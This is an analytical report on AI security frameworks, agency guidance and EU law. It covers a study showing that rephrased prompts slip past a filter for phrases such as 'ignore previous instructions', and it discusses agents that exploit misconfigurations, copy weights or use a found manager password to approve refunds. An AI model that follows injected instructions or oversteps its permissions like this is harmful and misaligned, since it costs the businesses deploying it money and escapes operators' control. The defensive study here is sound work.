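NIST planned to issue drafts of the first two reports by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In early December the page for the project, by then renamed COSIS, still listed only the concept paper and the outline. NIST had last updated the page on 20 October. The kettle shop would need the generative and agent overlays, but NIST has published no controls for either.

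NIST chose SP 800-53 because many organisations already use it and because, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, the security of AI systems is closely tied to that of the computers they run on. Federal agencies therefore don't have to start again. However, the overlays assume that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which has nearly 300 controls and enhancements. NIST asked workshop participants whether that baseline captures the risks of AI. The baseline is also far more than most small firms can implement, and they would do better to borrow individual ideas from the scheme, such as separate identities.

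### The Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, NIST IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is for people who plan security programmes. Unlike an overlay, which lists controls, it lists the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds advice on three areas: protecting AI systems (Secure), using AI for defence (Defend), and withstanding attacks that use AI (Thwart).

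Outcome PR.AA-05 addresses the same subject as AC-06. Under it, the organisation sets access permissions by policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows least privilege. The draft's general advice is to give AI systems their own permissions and to give each agent only those its role requires. Its more specific advice differs across the three areas.

| Area | Advice on access permissions | Priority |
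|---|---|---|
| Secure | AI systems may need new policies, because they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways | 1 (high) |
| Defend | Review the privileges of defensive agents periodically, as for other privileged accounts | 2 (moderate) |
| Thwart | Standard practices apply; maintain strong access policies against attempts to steal credentials, such as mass password guessing | 1 (high) |

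Megas and colleagues point to 12 controls in SP 800-53, including AC-06, and to other catalogues for ways to reach the outcome. A head of security can use the row to see what the programme is missing, but an engineer configuring an account needs the control.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Many readers found the priorities unclear, partly because the lowest level was called "Foundational", which sounds essential. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, proposed dropping the priorities because they vary between sectors, could conflict with those in NIST's other profiles and would soon go out of date. These are good reasons, but three months earlier NIST had told its workshop that security chiefs were already busy and could benefit from prioritisation. Without the rankings, the profile will suit more organisations but give less help to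 those with too little time to do everything.

Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST used throughout the draft where AI changes nothing important. For example, encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. The commenters said the phrase could hide risks specific to language models, such as prompt attacks and the theft of weights. NIST would prefer to say instead that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the security programme. This wording avoids the argument over what counts as standard, but it does not answer the objection, because NIST's preferred definition of it still treats an organisation's existing security programme as sufficient for AI systems.

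The project has also changed its name. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft after the one from December 2025.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit behind MAESTRO, released its finished catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), in July 2025. It builds on the organisation's older matrix for cloud computing and has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 objectives. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the more important change is that the controls now come with materials for assessment, audits and mapping to other standards.

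Most of the domains, such as identity management and data protection, are familiar from cloud security, but Model Security is new. One of its controls, MDS-13, covers secure model serialisation, which means saving a model to a file so that hidden code can't run when someone loads it. This addresses the risk Vassilev warns about with pickle files. AIS-15, in the application security domain, covers prompt injection.

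The matrix also shows who owns or shares responsibility for a control: cloud providers, model providers, companies that run the services connecting models to applications, application providers and customers. For MDS-13, a sensible division would have the model provider publish its files in a safe format and the application provider refuse to load anything else. The kettle shop rents its model and never loads a file, so it would only need to ask its supplier about this control. AIS-15 is harder to divide because the model provider can train the model to resist injected instructions, but only the shop can prevent its refund tool from acting on them.

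The total of 247 controls is a poor measure of how much the matrix adds for AI. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared the matrix with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and found that AIUC-1 had no equivalent for 104 of the controls, or 42%. Of these, 97 cover matters such as physical security, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to general standards. Only seven are specific to AI, including the two above and one on testing the response to AI incidents, and that count is far more informative than the 42%. The alliance was comparing another organisation's standard with its own, but its breakdown is fair to AIUC-1.

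Catalogues also divide the same work into different numbers of controls. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a third-party table, maps NIST's single control on account management to 11 controls in the matrix. The number of controls a company reports having implemented therefore means little unless the company also names the catalogue.

Companies can show compliance through STAR for AI, the alliance's public registry. The registry accepts both self-assessments and outside audits, so a customer should check which kind a supplier has. The alliance is also preparing an annex on catastrophic risks. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the alliance plans pilot assessments and assessor training in the first half of 2027 and the first registry entries in the second half.

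### Frameworks from companies

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 as six broad principles, such as extending existing security to AI and automating defences. It later added a map of 15 risks with controls for each, and noted whether the model's maker or the company using the model should apply them. In October 2025 Google extended SAIF to agents with rules that each agent must have a human controller, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. The refund assistant would satisfy these rules if a named manager were in charge of it, the tool had a cap, and the shop logged every call.

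Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, has a more detailed framework called DASF. Its second version, from 2025, lists 62 risks and 64 controls and gives instructions for applying the controls on Databricks' platform. This makes it much more convenient than SP 800-53 for Databricks customers. Other teams have to work out the equivalent settings themselves, so the framework favours Databricks' product even where a control is not specific to it.

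The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) pools such work. It began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body. Its founders included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. Members have written guidance on signing model files, responding to AI incidents, designing agents and securing MCP. In 2025, Google gave the coalition the data behind SAIF's risk map, which lets competitors correct entries that suit only Google. But the coalition consists largely of companies that sell AI or security products, and customers have less influence.

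OWASP's GenAI Security Project received the Agent Control Standard as a donation in 2026. OWASP announced it in September as a step towards "practical runtime enforcement", which means checking an agent's actions while it works. If the refund assistant tried to pay £400 for a £30 kettle, such a check would stop the payment before it reached the bank, whatever had caused the request. A yearly audit could find only that the cap was missing or that the money had gone. WitnessAI, a project sponsor, praised the standard in the announcement and stands to gain if buyers start to demand runtime checks. A team can also write a simple check itself.

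| Framework | Who checks compliance | Publisher's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's planned overlays | Assessors of federal systems; other organisations check themselves | None |
| AI Controls Matrix | The company itself or an outside auditor | The alliance runs the registry and offers training |
| SAIF | The company itself | Google sells AI and cloud services |
| DASF | The company itself | The instructions are for Databricks' platform |
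| CoSAI's guidance | The company itself | Many members sell AI or security products |

The publishers can reasonably answer suspicions about their motives by pointing to their experience and speed. A company that runs AI for millions of people sees attacks that victims never report, and it learns which safeguards break the product or annoy staff into switching them off. It can also act faster than NIST, which has yet to draft its agent overlay, while Google had rules for agents more than a year ago.

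Outsiders cannot check that private experience, and it hasn't made the companies' products safe. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported vulnerabilities to three leading American AI companies, which fixed them. OpenAI credited the centre with finding a series of flaws that could compromise ChatGPT's agent mode. Companies are probably the best source of instructions for their own platforms, but buyers have less reason to trust that the companies' lists are complete, particularly about risks that the companies' products create.

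NIST also uses company material. For the Secure part of PR.AA-05, Megas and colleagues cite 23 of Databricks' 64 controls. Citing more than a third of the catalogue shows that the subjects overlap but gives an engineer little idea where to start. The draft includes a disclaimer that naming a product does not imply endorsement.

### Do the controls close the risks?

A table that matches a control to a risk records someone's judgement that the control helps. Few researchers have tested such matches by switching controls on and off. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) did this for five of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list.

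He built four small programs that imitate LLM applications. The first had no defences. The second had a filter that refused any message matching one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions". The third had no filter but capped the length of replies, permitted only one model, and accepted at most five requests a second from one address. The fourth had all these defences, and it also required a login to see its tools and removed credentials and personal data from prompts and replies. An automated scanner then sent 17 kinds of attack to each program and counted the signs of vulnerable behaviour. One attack could produce several signs because the scanner tried it at several addresses.

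| OWASP 2025 category | No defences | Filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Ten repetitions gave identical counts, as expected from programs that always respond in the same way. The filter affected only the two categories it was designed for. The program with usage limits rejected the scanner's later prompt injection requests only because they came too fast. It had no means of recognising an attack, so an attacker who sent requests more slowly would have got through. Maiorano points out that a company that raises its rate limit, perhaps for a paying customer, may expose a data leak that nobody knew about.

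He then wrote a larger set of 60 attack prompts, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rephrase each one five times, and sent them all slowly enough to avoid the rate limit. The filter blocked 4 of the 20 original prompt injections (20%) and 5 of the 100 rephrased ones (5%). For attempts to extract the system prompt, it blocked 2 of the 8 originals (25%) and none of the 40 rephrased ones. The program with all the defences, which had a perfect score in the first test, did no better on these prompts, because the filter was its only defence that could refuse them.

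These samples are small, so two blocked prompts out of eight are weak evidence for a 25% block rate. The filter was also deliberately simple, so the figures do not apply to the best commercial products. But the direction of the result is convincing, because a filter that looks for fixed phrases will miss attacks that avoid them.

Two of the paper's other conclusions have less support. Maiorano reports that rephrasing did not weaken the usage limits, but the slow test could not show this because the limits blocked nothing even before rephrasing. A spending cap should still work whatever an attacker writes, because it counts requests and text without interpreting them. Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini, behind the full set of defences and found that its safety training blocked nothing extra. However, the test detected refusals only by a stock phrase or an error code, so it could have missed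 refusals that Gemini put in its own words.

The result for Excessive Agency needs the most caution. The scanner looked for a list of tools that anyone could open without logging in, and a login requirement removed all six findings. An exposed list is a real flaw, but it is a small part of what OWASP means by the term. The kettle shop could put its tools behind a login and have no findings on this test, but its assistant could still pay £400 for a £30 kettle.

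## What do national cybersecurity agencies advise?

National cybersecurity agencies give broader advice than the control catalogues. They write for managers as well as engineers, focus on who should be responsible for what, and usually leave the exact settings to each organisation. Since 2023 they have published much of this advice jointly.

### The guidelines of 2023 and their successors

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA led the first of these documents, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023. It was backed by 23 agencies from 18 countries: the UK, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Chile, Nigeria and seven countries in continental Europe. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life cycle.

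- Secure design: check that the task needs AI at all, model the threats, and restrict the actions that AI components can trigger.
- Secure development: vet suppliers, keep track of models, data and prompts, and document them.
- Secure deployment: protect the model and its infrastructure, plan for incidents, and release a system only after security testing.
- Secure operation and maintenance: monitor inputs and behaviour, treat major updates like new versions, and share lessons with others.

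The agencies place most of the responsibility on providers, meaning whoever develops an AI system and offers it under their own name, because users usually can't see enough of a system, or don't know enough about it, to judge its risks. A provider should therefore build in safeguards, make the most secure setting the default, and supply good audit logs at no extra charge. If it can't remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the product safely. The kettle shop is both a user and a provider. It can expect its model supplier to warn it about prompt injection, but it is responsible for giving its own customers a refund tool that doesn't follow injected instructions.

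Later joint papers covered parts of this subject in more depth. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) added advice for organisations that run models built by others, such as restricting access to the model's weights. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) recommended recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes to it. In December 2025 the agencies published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control machinery in places such as power stations. They recommended human oversight and fail-safes because errors in these systems can injure people.

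On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes it as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents. *Joint Guidance*, a notice from the New Zealand agency (NCSC-NZ), lists both attacks on agents and risks from agents' own behaviour.

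TechInformed reports that the agencies advise organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and not to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The website TinyFish quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. For the kettle shop, this could mean letting the assistant only draft replies at first, and later holding each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money, which is the kind of inefficiency the agencies want companies to accept.

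### The UK Code of Practice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, builds on the 2023 guidelines and separates essential practices from desirable ones, which the guidelines do not do. It has 13 principles and adds a fifth phase for the end of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks; 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
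| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

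The Code gives duties mainly to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own organisation, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. End-users and affected entities (people and technologies that the system affects indirectly) mostly receive protection.

One organisation can have several roles, and the boundaries are not always clear. The Code's guidance describes an organisation that only uses AI components from others as a likely system operator. The kettle shop rents its model, but it created a system by writing the system prompt and connecting the refund tool, so it is better described as a developer too. The distinction matters because some principles, including the one on documentation, apply mainly to developers.

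In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it must do everything marked "shall". Under one provision, an organisation that works with an outside provider *shall* investigate that provider's security and *should* ensure that the provider follows the Code. The kettle shop can meet the requirement by reading its supplier's security reports, but it has no power to make a large AI company follow the Code.

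### From the Code to a European standard

The UK government wrote the Code as the basis for an international standard and submitted it to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| May 2025 | ETSI publishes a guide with examples, TR 104 128 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards bodies review the text as a proposed European standard |
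| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts the standard, EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to publish or endorse it, and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it |

The requirements barely changed on the way to becoming a European standard. In the specification, ETSI (2025) added ongoing maintenance to the system operator's role and noted how the roles correspond to those in the EU AI Act. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard itself, made a more important change. The specification had listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including ATLAS's mitigations and frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon. The European standard lists them only as useful reading, so an assessor can't fail a company for not following Google's framework.

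The standard has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. ETSI requires system operators to log what the system and its users do but, oddly, only recommends that they analyse the logs. A company could therefore meet every monitoring requirement without ever noticing an attack recorded in its logs.

### One principle in practice

Principle 8, on documenting data, models and prompts, has six provisions. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests measures for several kinds of product, including a chatbot application that uses another company's model. It applies most of the developers' provisions to that chatbot, which supports treating the kettle shop as a developer. The standard refers to another document, TS 104 216, for conformance assessment. The guide doesn't list evidence for assessors, so the last column of the table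 is an inference about what an assessor might reasonably request from the shop.

| Provision | Strength | ETSI's suggestion for a chatbot | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an audit trail of the design and maintenance plans | Shall | Record how the team monitors the system and uses feedback to update it | Dated notes on decisions, such as why staff approve refunds over £50 |
| Include security details, such as data sources, limits and likely failures | Should | Describe the prompts, searchable sources, safeguards and failure scenarios | A description that matches the assistant now running |
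| Release cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal any change to a file) for model components given to others | Shall | Not applicable | Confirmation that the shop distributes no model |
| Document how the developer obtained and used public training data | Shall | Document any public data that the chatbot searches | A list of public sources, including review sites |
| Record the web address and time of collection | Should | Log both for all data that the chatbot searches | A few log entries that the assessor can trace to their sources |
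| Log changes to prompts and configuration | Should | Log every change, and alert administrators when someone alters a critical prompt | The current system prompt beside the last logged version, and an alert from a test change |

The last provision would probably help the shop most. If the assistant suddenly began to approve false claims, the log would show whether a colleague had edited the system prompt the day before. But the provision is only a recommendation, so an assessor could not treat a missing log as a breach of the standard.

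Good records also don't stop the refund tool from overpaying. A more relevant provision, under Principle 2, requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and to assess the risks of those permissions, but it sets no limit on refunds.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

The American agencies' newest document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), has a narrower scope. It sets out ten voluntary practices, in five stages, for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Some of the advice may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

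1. Prepare: build technical controls, and train staff to respond.
2. Detect: watch for unexpected activity, and protect the monitoring itself.
3. Respond: collect evidence, and stop the activity.
4. Recover: check and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
5. Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

The agencies' most unusual advice is for the preparation stage. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. Developers should run agents on single-use infrastructure, limit network access to an approved list where possible, and block channels through which an agent could copy its model's weights or run a model unmonitored. Both people and AI systems should test these controls, but developers should use AI only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems.

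The practices concern "SI control incidents", in which agents break their operators' controls through "significant uninstructed actions". The term excludes actions caused mainly by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because in those cases an adversary instructed the agent. For example, it could be a control incident if the shop's assistant found a manager's password in a settings file and used it to approve a refund in order to finish its task. The same refund would be the result of an attack if a customer's email had told the assistant to use the password. Near-misses, which could foreseeably have become incidents, have a separate definition.

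An agent can cause a control incident without harming any outsider, and the harm does not have to involve computers. The agencies mention unauthorised payments and the manipulation of machinery. The AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target, as it or its data would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The announcement (NSA, 2026) defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. This definition would include the customer's email, but might exclude an agent that broke out of a test environment and did no damage. Anyone who reports or counts such incidents should use the definition in the document itself. Even with that definition, investigators may not know at first whether the agent received hostile instructions, so they need the evidence from the third stage to classify the event.

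More guidance is likely. In its report on the May workshop, NIST listed an update to its general incident-response guidelines as future work, along with clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users.

### Is the advice too general?

Much of the advice in the 2023 guidelines was familiar, but it is still useful because familiar flaws do serious damage in AI products, as the one-click attack on OpenClaw showed. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) raised a weak objection when it called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts.

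Vagueness is a more serious problem. The UK Code and the European standard both require developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but neither defines a test or a pass mark. If this means withstanding every attack, no LLM application can comply, because nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection. A looser reading would let almost any company claim compliance, but it is probably the intended one, since both documents acknowledge that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place.

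The agencies argue for principles because organisations face different threats and the technology changes quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how developers carry out their practices. The record so far supports this argument. The 2023 advice to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger predates MCP by a year, and it still applies to the main fault in the refund assistant. A detailed rule from the same period might have required a filter for known attack phrases, but Maiorano's experiment showed that rewording easily defeats a simple filter.

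A publisher can keep a principle stable and pair it with a test that it revises more often. ETSI does this by putting conformance assessment in a separate document. The agencies' joint guidelines have no equivalent document, so critics are right that two companies can both claim to follow these guidelines while doing very different things.

The advice is also voluntary unless a contract requires it. Lawyers can copy the "shall" provisions into such a contract. Small buyers have the most to gain from the principle that providers should bear the burden, but they can't impose these terms on a large AI company.

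There is much more evidence that people approve of the Code than that organisations follow it. In a consultation between May and August 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed the UK government's plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. But respondents were judging a draft, and these figures don't measure how many organisations follow the Code. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article published five months after the European standard's adoption, lists the many bodies that helped to develop the standard but doesn't give the number of adopters. A company can endorse all 13 principles without having tested its recovery plan for an AI incident, so a useful survey would ask about particular requirements like this one.

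## What do EU law and formal standards require?

Two EU regulations impose security duties on companies that sell into the European market, and authorities can fine companies that don't comply. Advice from cybersecurity agencies, by contrast, is usually not binding. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models according to the risk they pose, and the Cyber Resilience Act regulates most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. A few security duties under each law already apply, and most of the rest begin in December 2027.

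### The AI Act's security duties

The AI Act's security rules for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

The main provision, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness mainly concerns errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system behaves. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems. The table illustrates these problems using a program that ranks job applications.

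| Term in Article 15 | Example |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false hiring records in the data from which the program learns |
| Model poisoning | The developer builds the program on a downloaded model that contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant hides text in a CV that makes the program rank it first |
| Confidentiality attacks | A stranger works out from the program's answers whether a certain person's CV was in the training data |
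| Model flaws | The program favours long CVs, and applicants find out |

The article does not mention prompt injection, but it covers any input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is broad enough to include hidden instructions. "Model flaws" is the vaguest term, since the Act does not define it and a flaw is not an attack.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test the model, including with simulated attacks. It also has to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, which includes preventing theft of the weights. The kettle shop does not have these duties, though its supplier may.

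### The new dates

Article 15 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026.

According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the delay left the Act's general application date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

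If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, the Omnibus also lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A provider could therefore rush a weak product to market in November 2027 and sell it for years. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

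### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024. It would cover a kettle that its owner can switch on from a phone, the phone app, and the manufacturer's cloud service if the kettle needs that service for one of its functions. The kettle shop's website assistant is probably outside the Act, because the shop runs it as part of its own service and does not supply it as a product. The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own rules.

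Manufacturers have to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results throughout its design and maintenance. The main requirements are as follows.

- The product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its default settings are secure.
- It controls access, protects the confidentiality and integrity of data, and collects only the data it needs.
- It exposes as few points of attack as possible and records relevant activity.
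- The manufacturer lists the product's software components, tests its security regularly and fixes vulnerabilities without delay.
- Security updates are normally free, and continue for at least five years unless people would expect to use the product for less time.

The first requirement is hard to apply to products built on an LLM, because developers know that prompt injection works and a strict reading would ban all such products. The Act allows a more sensible reading, since it defines a vulnerability as "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, and the manufacturer applies the requirement on the basis of its own risk assessment. On this reading, the manufacturer would manage the risk that a model may follow instructions in a stranger's text, but if a tool lets that text empty a bank account, the manufacturer would have to fix that vulnerability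 before launch.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, 15 months before the other duties. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available for a vulnerability, and one month after the fuller notification for an incident. Reports go through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

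These duties apply whether or not the flaw has a CVE number, and they also cover products that went on sale before the Act applied. The remaining requirements begin on 11 December 2027. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### How one law counts towards the other

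The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act require companies to consider cybersecurity from the design stage. To limit duplication, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets a high-risk AI product satisfy the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. The Omnibus added a matching paragraph to the AI Act.

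The shortcut in Article 12 mostly reduces paperwork. It applies only if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A company that encrypted its data and patched its servers but never tested its model against hostile inputs would fail the last condition. Even when the shortcut applies, the duties on accuracy and robustness remain. AI in medical devices cannot use it because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes those devices.

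### One product under both laws

Suppose a software company sells employers a program that ranks job applications. The program runs on the employer's computers and downloads updates, so it falls under both laws. The company first sells version 1 on 1 March 2027. A year later it releases version 2, which replaces a simple scoring model with an LLM.

| Date | What the company has to do | Law |
|---|---|---|
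| 1 March 2027 | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from the first day of sale | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
| 2 December 2027 | Nothing new for version 1, if its design stays the same | AI Act, Article 111 |
| 11 December 2027 | Nothing new for copies it has already sold, unless it substantially modifies them | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 69 |
| 1 March 2028 | Make version 2 appropriately accurate, robust and secure against attack | AI Act, Article 15 |
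| 1 March 2028 | Assess version 2's risks, meet the security requirements and declare conformity | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 and Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Bring version 1 into line if the company intended it for public authorities | AI Act, Article 111 |
| At least until 1 March 2033 | Fix vulnerabilities in version 2 and supply security updates | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 |

The last row assumes that employers expect to use the program for at least five years. The third row needs care because the Omnibus expressly lets a provider keep selling copies of an older AI system, but the transitional article of the Cyber Resilience Act has no such wording. The company should not assume that a copy of version 1 sold in January 2028 is exempt.

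In May 2028, an employer notices that an applicant reached the top of the list by adding white text on a white background to their CV, telling the program to rank it first. The employer informs the company at 9 a.m. on Monday. If this counts as an exploited vulnerability, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The company could argue that the applicant is not a "malicious actor", but the Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a "susceptibility", and reporting costs much less than a fine.

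If the company then issues an update that strips invisible text from CVs, the 14 days for the final report begin, even though applicants can still put instructions in visible text. Under the Act, a mitigation counts as well as a complete fix, which suits LLMs better than a CVE record that lists a version as either affected or fixed.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 15 does not specify how many altered CVs version 2 must withstand. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are developed in four steps.

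1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that supports a particular law.
2. A technical committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment on it in a stage called the enquiry.
3. The standards bodies approve and publish the final text.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fourth step, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but they can still show that the product falls short. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to justify its own approach. Only a cited standard gives this presumption, so ETSI's EN 304 223 does not give it merely because it is a European standard. Codes of practice do not give it either, according to the Omnibus, although providers of general-purpose models may rely on codes that the Commission has assessed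 as adequate.

The draft standard intended for Article 15 is prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, sent out for enquiry in May 2026. Under the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The measures closely follow the wording of Article 15. For example, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning attacks.

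This structure will help a company show which legal phrase each measure addresses, but it suits older kinds of AI best. The draft covers threats to generative models, including LLMs, in one clause of about a page, while data poisoning gets more than two pages. The draft doesn't cover conventional security, such as protecting the servers, so a company that followed it fully would still need other standards for the rest of its system.

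### Why the standard is late

The enquiry began more than eight months after its scheduled date of 27 August 2025. CEN-CENELEC forecast publication for 12 January 2027, less than 11 months before Article 15 starts to apply to uses such as recruitment. After publication, the Commission still has to cite the standard. In Germany, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) invited public comments until 15 July.

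The delay is partly due to committees having to seek agreement among the standards bodies of 34 countries. The subject is also harder than most. A standard for lifts can draw on a century of engineering, but this committee had to write requirements for systems as different as face-recognition cameras and programs that read CVs, while researchers kept breaking the available defences. International standards were not ready in time to help. The draft takes its definition of data poisoning from an ISO document that was itself still a draft.

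To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards with a positive enquiry could skip the final formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. This is a reasonable trade because companies need some text to work from, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

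The Omnibus cites late standards and slow preparations by national authorities as main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The new dates are fixed, so Article 15 will apply in December 2027 whether or not prEN 18282 is ready.

### The ISO and IEC standards

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have approached AI security from another direction. Three of their documents matter most here.

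| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Still a draft international standard in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Guidance on protecting privacy in AI systems | Still a draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Published in December 2023 |

The first two contain guidance, so organisations can follow them but cannot be certified against them. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so a company can hire an independent certification body to audit its compliance and issue a certificate.

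A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs part of its work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides which AI activities the system covers, assesses their risks and effects on people, chooses controls, checks whether staff follow them and corrects what goes wrong. A certificate is good evidence that somebody is responsible for AI risks and that the organisation reviews them regularly. This is useful when assessing a supplier, because companies without such routines tend to learn of problems only when customers report them.

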